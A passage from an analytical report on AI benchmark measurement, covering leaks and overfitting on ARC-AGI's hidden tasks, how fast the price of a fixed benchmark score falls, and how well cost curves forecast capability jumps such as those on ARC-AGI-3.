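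Keeping the tasks private would have reduced the contamination but not the flaws, and secrecy can make flaws harder to find. OpenAI could audit both benchmarks because it had the tasks and the tests. Nobody outside ARC Prize and its few trusted partners can audit the private ARC tasks, although ARC Prize did check that ordinary people could solve them.

### Training on the kind of task

ARC Prize sends its grid puzzles to language models as arrays of digits. People see the same puzzles in colour, with 3 shown as green and 6 as magenta, but the prompt doesn't mention colours or the name of the benchmark. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one task included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid".

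Both colours were right. Matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get these two right only once in 90 tries, so Gemini had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public tasks have been online since 2019. The result shows that the model identified the type of test from the digits alone. It doesn't show that Gemini had been trained on a hidden task, and the colour code, in which 3 means green, isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

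*ARC Prize 2025* cites the finding as evidence of "knowledge-dependent overfitting". A model can overfit in this way without seeing any of the test tasks, by training so thoroughly on one kind of task that it solves new examples much better than equally hard problems of an unfamiliar kind.

A developer can generate training puzzles automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the benchmark of that name, describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. The loop can produce millions of puzzles. By 2024, anyone could also download a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks, or a program that generates unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest on the private set, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, so even the best-protected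 scores benefit from this kind of training.

ARC Prize believes that commercial models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but says it can't tell whether developers intended this or how much it raised scores. Familiarity with the public tasks doesn't seem to be enough for a high score, since *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after those tasks appeared.

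An evaluator could easily test part of the effect by changing which color each digit stands for in every hidden puzzle, so that 3 no longer means green, or by replacing the digits with letters. If a model's score dropped sharply, the model had been relying on the familiar code. The test wouldn't detect familiarity with the puzzles' rules, which probably matters more.

Whether this overfitting is a problem depends on how people use the score. A company that needs to solve grid puzzles has no reason to mind that a model practised on millions of them. But the practice should seriously concern a researcher who uses the score to judge how well the model learns new things, because Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to discount practice.

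#### The case of o3-preview

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set for ARC-AGI-1, or 300 of its 400 tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* later described this as 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that meant all 800 public tasks, at least 200 of the tasks used for training would have come from the public evaluation set, and o3-preview's scores on that set would mean little. The original wording is more specific and probably right.

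OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC Prize's public training tasks. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize publishes those tasks for people to train on, and it doesn't suggest that the model had seen the hidden tasks. However, it does mean that o3-preview had already trained on tasks in the same format before it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training on 300 ARC tasks helped o3, because ARC Prize didn't test the same model without it. The o3 released in April 2025, which had no direct training on ARC, scored 53% at medium effort, 23 points lower than the version trained on the tasks. But the April model also used less computation and had been tuned for chat, so the difference can't be attributed to the ARC tasks. OpenAI could have settled the question by training the same model with and without them.

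#### Making hidden tasks different from public ones

To address this problem, ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one.

High scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on the hidden ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that coding agents came close to the maximum score on the 25 public games, but describes this as saturation of the public set only. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after those games, so their training data may have included material about the games. The researchers hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game by how it looks or responds.

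Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. If these hidden games differ from the public ones as much as ARC Prize says, the model can't have reached that score by memorising the public games. It could still have reached it by training on many similar games, and a hidden set made up of the same kind of game can't rule that out.

Designers can at least check that hidden tasks aren't near-copies of public ones. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared tasks by eye and asked whether one program would probably solve both. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of learning over a long series of tasks, automates this check. Its designers ran the solver for each proposed hidden rule on all 1,920 public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks. They dropped six rules whose solvers each worked on one to three public tasks, which suggests that people trying to write new rules can reinvent old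 ones. This check finds duplicates, but it can't show whether a model has been trained on thousands of similar rules.

### Leaks through scores

Contestants can also learn about a private set from their own scores. The ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024, and *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that about 10,000 scores on them became known in that time. A team that leaves one task blank and sees its score fall knows that its system had solved that task. Repeatedly tuning a system against its scores also leaks information about the tasks, even if no one intends it.

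This kind of leak reveals far less than the tasks themselves would. ARC Prize has since reduced it by running the private test only after a contest closes.

### What 120 tasks can detect

Even if a leak raises a model's score, a small test may not show it. For a model that scores 85% on 120 tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{120}}\approx 3.3\text{ percentage points}$$

The difference between scores on two such sets has a standard error of about 4.6 points, since both scores vary. A gap of less than about 9 points could plausibly be due to chance.

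Suppose a fraction *q* of the hidden tasks leaks, and a model that would score *p* without the leak now gets all the leaked tasks right. It would have solved a share *p* of them anyway, so its score rises by *q*(1 − *p*).

| Share of hidden tasks leaked | Gain if the honest score is 30% | Gain if the honest score is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 14 points | 3 points |
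| 50% | 35 points | 7.5 points |

If a model already scores 85%, its developer could have half of the hidden tasks and the resulting gain could still be explained by chance. Leaks become harder to detect as models improve, although they also distort the score less.

ARC Prize's 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 can reject uncontaminated systems by chance and can also fail to detect a leak of a fifth of the tasks.

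*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes one of the strongest entries of early 2026, shows how easily an honest system could exceed the limit. Its solver scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The gap of 3.2 points is slightly outside the current limit, but ARC Prize verified the result. The two runs also used different settings, because the zero-retention rule, which is meant to protect the semi-private tasks, restricted how the solver could write and run code on them. The restriction lowered the solver's accuracy and raised its cost, which was $38.99 per task on the semi-private set compared with $19.69 on the public one.

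ARC Prize also uses a single run rather than an average, which adds avoidable noise. Suppose a system always solves 90 of 120 tasks, always fails 6, and solves each of the other 24 half the time. Its average score is 85%. Even if the public and hidden sets were perfectly matched, the scores from one run on each would differ by more than 3 points about 31% of the time. Averages of four runs on each set would differ by that much only about 4% of the time, but the test would cost four times as much.

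Repeated runs can't correct for a hidden set that happens to contain easier tasks, so ARC Prize would need more tasks. Each set would need roughly 2,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at this level. Running 2,000 tasks would cost about $3,700 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh and about $78,000 with the solver that scored 72.9%. Writing and checking the tasks would be a bigger obstacle. In all its human testing for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tried 1,848 test grids and left many of them out of the benchmark.

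### Whether a narrowing gap means a leak

ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak, but the gap also shrinks when a model performs better. In o3-preview's two runs, the gap was 7.1 points with 6 samples per task and 4 points with 1,024. Both runs used the same model, so the extra computation narrowed the gap without any new exposure to the test tasks.

Comparing the odds of success, meaning the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, avoids much of this problem. In both runs, o3-preview's odds on a semi-private task were about 65% of its odds on a public one. Such a close match is probably partly luck, but the table shows how the gap would change as a model improved if the ratio stayed at 65%.

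| Public score | Semi-private score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 39.4% | 10.6 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 95% | 92.5% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 0.5 |

If a model improved from 50% to 95% on the public tasks, the gap between its public and semi-private scores would fall by three-quarters even without a leak. ARC Prize could track the ratio of the odds instead, since a leak would raise it. With only 120 tasks, the ratio would be very uncertain, especially near the maximum score, where one more failure can change it a lot. Neither measure can reveal much about GPT-6 Astra, because it failed almost nothing on the semi-private games.

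ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether ARC-AGI-3's public or hidden games are harder, so it is unclear whether a leak of the hidden games would narrow or widen the gap between public and hidden scores. A leak would raise the hidden scores, which would at first narrow the gap if the hidden games are harder but widen it if the public games are. In the second case, checking for a narrowing gap would not detect the leak.

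The fully private set would be a better comparison, because its tasks never go to a model provider. ARC Prize could run a large downloadable model offline on both hidden sets and see whether it did unusually well on the semi-private one. To check whether one set is easier, it could also run small contest models trained from scratch, which can't have learned from leaked tasks unless their makers had them.

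## How fast the price of a given score falls

New models change both the best score on a benchmark and the cost of reaching the older ones. To measure the second change, researchers fix a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. If model *m* costs $c_m$ per task, the price of score *s* at time *t* is

$$C_s(t)=\min\{c_m : \text{model } m \text{ is on sale at time } t \text{ and scores at least } s\}$$

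The price $C_s(t)$ of a given score $s$ falls in steps, because it changes only when a cheaper model appears or a provider changes its rates. Researchers fit a straight line to its logarithm, $\log C_s(t) = a - bt$. If $t$ is in years and the logarithm is natural, the price falls by a factor of $e^b$ a year.

The measured fall in price can depend greatly on the starting point. On ARC-AGI-2, the price of a 50% score fell about 750-fold in eight months, from $30 per task with Poetiq in early December 2025 to 4 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. If the series starts a few days later with GPT-5.2, at $1.90 per task, the fall is only about 48-fold.

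### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year

In the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman and Emberson (2026) applied this method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. For each score, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached it. Since 2023, the price of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter on average. At that rate, about 8% of the price (0.53<sup>4</sup>) is left after a year, a 13-fold fall.

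The average combines quite different rates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, put the fall at 39% to 43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) for game-based puzzles and 50% to 52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year) for mathematics. The declines were also uneven over time. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), FrontierMath prices changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

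The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first the price falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the slowdown is steady, a newly reached score gets about 37 times cheaper in its first year and 9 times cheaper in its second. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. Another reason is probably that the first model to reach a score is often a large one running at high effort, which leaves many ways to reach the same score for less.

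The price fell even faster in a recent example. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra, then about two months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. At Epoch AI's starting rate, the cost of that score would have fallen by only about half in that time. Annualized, this one comparison would give a fall of nearly 90,000-fold, so two models released a few weeks apart are very weak evidence of the trend.

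Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers "should not be read as exact". For a sixth benchmark, the range of 7- to 19-fold is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than any margin of error around 13. Even this range may be too narrow, because many of the same models appear on all five benchmarks, so one unusually cheap release can lower several prices at once.

Comparisons with other technologies are less exact because they cover different periods. Epoch AI finds that AI prices have fallen 18 times faster than lithium battery prices, which fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or 13% a year. The AI figure rests on three years of measured prices and a rougher extension back to 2021, while the battery figure covers three decades. The price series for computing ends in 2001, and the one for electricity ends in 1973.

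### The 725-fold example

Epoch AI's leading example shows a much faster fall in price than its average of 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives this 725-fold drop as an example straight after the average, but it works out at more than 80-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold, to about 0.6 cents.

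Some details of the example are also unclear. Roodman and Bye date the first model to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April, so either the name or the date is probably wrong. If the 30-cent figure is for the April model, the fall took about 15 months and was even faster. TechSpot gives Epoch AI's main threshold on GPQA Diamond as 81.25%, not 75%. These may be the same threshold, since someone who knew 75% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 81.25% on average.

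At a price of $0.0004, GPT-5.6 Luna must have answered with almost no reasoning, unless Epoch AI applied a discount. *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* lists Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those rates, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens. A 200-token question would use half the money and leave enough for about 33 output tokens.

At the full o3's launch price of $40 per million output tokens, 30 cents would buy about 7,500 tokens. The price per output token fell less than 7-fold between the two models, so most of the 725-fold drop came from writing fewer tokens. That could be real progress, if Luna learned things in training that the earlier model had to work out. But a model that had memorised the questions, which have been public since 2023, would also write fewer tokens. An evaluator could test for memorisation by running Luna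 at the same setting on new questions of the same difficulty, as researchers did for school arithmetic with GSM1k.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year, in *The Price of Progress*, first posted in November 2025. They took old token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

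They did not fit a separate line for each threshold in their main analysis. For each benchmark, they estimated

$$\log(\text{benchmark cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} + \beta_2 t$$

$\beta_2$ measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score, and is negative when cost falls. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

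| Benchmark | Fall per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The SWE-bench estimate is based on 13 data points. Its interval includes factors below 1, which mean rising prices, so the data are consistent with no fall on that benchmark. Epoch AI's 13-fold average is within the interval for mathematics and slightly above the interval for GPQA Diamond.

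Gundlach and colleagues then estimated what was driving the fall. They ran the same regression on open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition should keep the price of these models near the cost of running them, so if prices fall faster among all models than among open-weight ones, the difference may reflect shrinking profit margins on closed models. They divided one rate by the other to get the part due to competition. They attributed another part to cheaper hardware and the remainder to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and designs that use fewer parameters per token.

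| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The estimate of about 3-fold a year for algorithms is similar on both benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring. The competition factor is much less certain because it is a ratio of two noisy estimates, and the intervals for all models and for open models overlap on both benchmarks. It would also be above 1 if closed models had improved faster for technical reasons.

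The hardware factor may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the estimate for algorithms to about 3.5.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even while the price of a given score falls. If prices fall 10-fold but a slightly higher record takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did. Epoch AI has argued that reasoning may not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching any given capability soon falls. That only helps buyers who can wait for the price to drop.

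### Other estimates

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that the price of a given score fell 9- to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls had all happened within the previous year and might not continue.

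Gundlach and colleagues cite Erol and colleagues' finding that cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024. The difference probably arises because Erol and colleagues include a human expert's fee in their framework, which keeps the average price high on a hard benchmark even when the models get much cheaper.

On WeirdML, the set of 19 machine-learning problems, the price of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is roughly a 64-fold fall each year. The exact rate depends on how one fits the line. Treating all the error as error in the price gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or 33-fold a year, while treating it all as error in the date gives 1.7 months, or 146-fold a year. On Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark with only about a year of data, the same choice moves the estimate from 31-fold to more than 3,000-fold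 a year.

Two estimates use Artificial Analysis' index. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, estimates that the price of a given score fell about 30-fold over the previous year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimates a fall of about 73-fold a year.

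*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate. It found that the average price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimate combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and mostly release a better one at a similar price.

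| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | price per token for a fixed score | three years to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| WeirdML | lowest cost per task for a fixed score | mid-2023 to mid-2025 | about 64-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | cost per task for a fixed index score | year to August 2026 | about 30-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | cost-of-pass, with an expert as fallback | models from 2024 and early 2025 | 3.2- and 24.5-fold |
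| Roodman and Emberson | lowest cost per task for a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a benchmark run at equal score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | average price per token at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Price per token and cost per task can fall at different rates. If the price per token falls 50-fold but the newer model writes 10 times as many tokens, the cost per task falls only 5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give this difference as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's earlier range, since reasoning models write many more tokens than their predecessors.

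Changes in token use can also have the opposite effect, as they did in the GPQA example. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among reasonably capable models fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required. If Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall is right for the same months, most of that fall must have come from models that needed fewer tokens to reach the same score. Zhu also tried to measure cost per task, but had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, so the results don't show whether it rose or fell. They also cover just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they aren't evidence against its estimate.

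Zhu's index falls slowly partly because it averages over the whole market. Prices fall at close to Epoch AI's rate for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but by 7% a year for one who stays with the same model. Most businesses are probably somewhere in between, since switching means testing the new model and often rewriting prompts.

The estimated rate of decline depends on the period studied because prices fall in bursts. In Zhu's main index, half of the total fall happened in two months of 2025, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues' data begin in April 2024, so they miss any unusually fast declines in the first year or so of commercial competition.

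### Whether easy scores inflate the average

The evidence suggests that high scores raise the average rate of decline more than easy scores do. Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond results into bands by score and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits Epoch AI's finding that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score.

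The price of low scores may also be reaching a floor. The cheapest models already answer in a few dozen tokens, and they still have to process the question. In the Luna example, processing a 200-token question would account for half of the $0.0004 cost. Shorter answers could save at most the other half, so any larger fall in price would have to come from cheaper tokens.

The average rate of decline therefore depends on the mix of old and new scores in the sample. If researchers keep adding new scores as models reach them, the average can stay near 13-fold a year even though the price of every score is falling more slowly over time.

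### Lucky, specialised and contaminated models

Choosing the cheapest model that passes a threshold favours models that scored well by luck or are unusually well suited to the test. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a cheap model with a true accuracy of 71% has up to an 11% chance of reaching 75% on a single run. With ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 68%. Epoch AI avoids most of this luck by running many models 8 to 16 times, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

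More runs don't help if a developer has tuned a cheap model to this kind of question. This problem could grow, since the minimum now covers far more models. In Zhu's data, about 14 models were above a middling capability level in January 2025, compared with about 268 in July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found that the annual price fall shrinks from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, and from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on Mock AIME, when they include models that are not on the frontier. They think this is because developers of the other models care more about speed or about abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. The slower rate is probably more accurate for buyers with those needs.

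Contamination would exaggerate the fall in price if it got worse over time. Later models are likely to have been trained on more discussions of a public benchmark, because these accumulate online. A constant level of contamination would make every model look cheaper by a similar factor and would not change the trend.

In Zhu's audit, six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked behaved differently for models released in different years, as contamination would cause. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it lowered the estimated annual price fall from 40–59%, depending on the statistical method, to 29–32%. So two capability scales can rank models almost identically and still give very different estimates of how fast prices are falling. Models from different years differ in other ways too, so the benchmark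 differences don't prove contamination, and under Zhu's main method the change in the estimate could be due to chance.

None of these studies uses hidden tasks as its main measure. Repeating Epoch AI's analysis on a semi-private set, where a cheap model is less likely to have seen the answers, would be a fairly direct check.

### Subsidised prices

Retail prices could also fall because investors subsidize them, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected. A constant subsidy would not affect the rate of decline, so the subsidy would have to keep growing. If, over three years, providers went from charging twice what a model costs to run to charging half, that change alone would lower prices 4-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year. Without it, a fall of 13-fold a year would be about 8-fold. A fall of 13-fold a year compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years, so subsidies could hardly explain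 the whole decline.

Open-weight models provide a partial check, since competition should keep their lowest price close to the cost of running them, as MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* also argues. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest available prices and still found a fall of more than 4-fold a year for open models on the frontier. Some companies that host these models may also be losing money, but it seems unlikely that their losses grew fast enough to produce most of the trend.

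### The cost of checking the work

Another reader pointed out that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and a person to approve the result, as well as the model's answer. Suppose a task costs $1 for the model and $2 for human review. If the model's price falls 13-fold over a year, the total drops to $2.08, a saving of 31%. Another 13-fold fall would save only 7 cents, so the buyer would gain more from a model that needs less checking.

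## What cost curves can and cannot forecast

If a model can already do a task but costs too much, the rate at which prices fall gives an estimate of when it will be cheap enough to use. It is much harder to forecast when models will do something that none can do yet, because there is no price to extrapolate.

### When an expensive result becomes affordable

Suppose a model can do a task for *C* dollars, a person charges *H* dollars, and the price of that level of performance falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, the model costs $C/r^t$. It costs the same as the person when

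$$t=\frac{\ln(C/H)}{\ln r}$$

In December 2024, the larger run of OpenAI's o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task. People did the same kind of puzzle for about $5, so the model cost about 912 times as much. To test the formula, the table applies it to this gap using three published estimates of how fast prices fall.

| Yearly fall in price | Years until the run costs $5 per task | Forecast date |
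|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.2 | early 2029 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | December 2027 |
| 13-fold | 2.7 | August 2027 |

It actually took about 14 months. The next table gives reported results on ARC-AGI-1. Those for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
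| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

A year after o3-preview, GPT-5.2 Pro beat its best score at about 1/390 of the price, still more than twice what a person charged. Two months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher for about a tenth of the human price. For the formula to predict that models would reach the human price in 14 months, prices would have had to fall about 340-fold a year.

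A vaguer forecast was more accurate. In its December 2024 post on o3-preview, ARC Prize told readers to plan for these abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

The formula also works much better on o3-preview's smaller run, which cost $27 per task. It predicts that a score of about 75% would cost $5 per task after 13 months if the price falls 5-fold a year, 9 months if it falls 10-fold and 8 months if it falls 13-fold. Gemini 3 Pro cost well under $5 after 11 months, so the price had fallen to $5 before then. This fits the two faster forecasts, while the slowest was a little late.

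Repeated attempts made the larger run about 170 times as expensive as the smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.5% without all those attempts, which removed that whole factor at once. Compared with the smaller run, it was only about 52 times cheaper. A price from the flat end of a cost-accuracy curve is therefore a bad starting point for this formula, because a modest improvement in the model can make that price fall sharply.

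The formula uses the logarithm of the starting price, so at a 10-fold yearly fall, a tenfold error in that price moves the forecast date by only one year. If the larger run had cost $456 per task, as it would at the released o3's later price, the three forecasts would have been 2.8, 2.0 and 1.8 years, which is still too slow. Assuming faster falls at the start also gives too slow a forecast. If the original starting price had fallen 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, as Epoch AI's estimates imply for a newly reached score, it would still have been about $14 after two years.

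#### Whether practice explains the speed

Training on similar puzzles probably helped, since developers can generate millions of ARC-like tasks. But o3-preview was also trained on 300 ARC tasks, so the starting price already reflected some of this training. Better methods may also have contributed. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its program for a task, the defining theme of that year.

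The price of a 75% score on ARC fell at a rate of about 80-fold a year, close to the 75-fold that Epoch AI found for newly reached scores on other benchmarks, so the speed of the decline isn't good evidence of special training on ARC. Most of those other benchmarks are public too, so practice or contamination could be speeding up the price declines on all of them. Repeating the price series on puzzles in a new format would be a better test.

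Practice matters more to a buyer who uses the ARC record to forecast the price of other work. Poetiq's system scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, but The Decoder reports that an observer objected that its approach might not transfer beyond the benchmark. The formula is safest when the price, the rate of decline and the human cost all come from the kind of work the buyer needs done.

### How ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to almost 100%

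ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The table shows how models did on its hidden games in the standard harness. Release dates are from Epoch AI, except GPT-6 Astra's.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | about 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
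| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize let it keep its private reasoning between moves, and 62.7% without that change. So about 62 of the roughly 99 points gained since GPT-5.5 came without the change, and the other 37 came with it. These figures don't cleanly separate the effects of the model and the harness, because ARC Prize didn't test GPT-5.5 with the new harness and had also improved the standard prompt in June. Still, most of the rise to 62.7% must have come from the models.

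GPT-5.5's cost-accuracy curve could not have predicted the next model's result, because a curve that stays near zero looks the same whether the next model will score 2% or 60%.

The trend across releases was more informative, but only from the end of July, by which time four models in a row, from GPT-5.5 to Opus 5, had set new records. A straight line through their scores, extended to 9 September, predicts about 34%, while a line through the logarithm of their odds (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) predicts about 71%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, between the two. Someone could therefore have forecast a large rise about six weeks ahead, but not its size. In early May, a forecast would have rested on only two scores, both below half a percent and from models released a week apart.

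Some of the earliest signs came from specialised harnesses on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 95% in the Schema harness. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported on 25 August that an agent using GPT-5.6 had won all 183 public levels with a perfect score. The cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals GPT-5.6 had written.

A player with a manual doesn't have to discover the rules, so the Gemini score is weak evidence about unfamiliar games. The public games had also been available for months. But the results did show that a model already on sale, whose verified score was still 7.8%, could play such games very well with enough help. This supports the case for testing models at high cost and with good software, even if few customers would use them that way.

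#### What the replays showed

In the spring, ARC Prize looked at 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Both models often identified what a button did but didn't infer what this meant for the game as a whole. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect, then kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on it. Opus 4.7 more often settled on a theory, but the theory was wrong.

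GPT-5.5 sometimes had the right idea, but its score of 0.43% did not reflect this. The replays gave forecasters a much better picture of what it lacked, mainly the ability to turn observations into one theory and stick to it. GPT-6 Astra's compact notes on rules and positions suggest that it had this ability. But forecasters could not tell from the replays whether developers would need four months or four years to build a model that had it.

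ARC Prize forecast that models would keep needing more actions than people, but this held only for brute-force methods. If it had also held for leading models, their scores would probably have risen gradually as they became more efficient. Instead, ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern", which probably helps explain why scores rose suddenly. Once a model understands a game, it can earn nearly all of the credit for it at once.

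#### Chollet's forecast for o3

François Chollet had more success with a forecast about ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's December 2024 post, he wrote that early tests suggested the new benchmark might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computation. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium when ARC Prize tested it the following April.

Chollet correctly forecast an upper limit for o3's score, but the limit was loose, since o3 scored only about a tenth of it. ARC Prize also tested a different version of o3 from the one he had in mind, and used less computation. Chollet added that a smart person would score over 95% with no training. The average person scored 60% in ARC Prize's tests, which doesn't contradict him, but his claim depends heavily on who counts as smart.

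Chollet's method was better than extrapolating a curve. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview had reached 87.5% and was still improving with more computation, so its curve gave no reason to expect such a low score on puzzles in the same format. GPT-5.5 later scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Trying a model on a few examples of a new kind of task is a much safer way to forecast its performance than extending its curve from an old task.

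Neither approach shows how long a benchmark will stay hard. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 a year after Chollet's forecast, and GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% four months later.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can depend less on any one benchmark by combining many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same approach to make simple forecasts of future capabilities and to look for sudden acceleration.

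Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(A-D)}}$$

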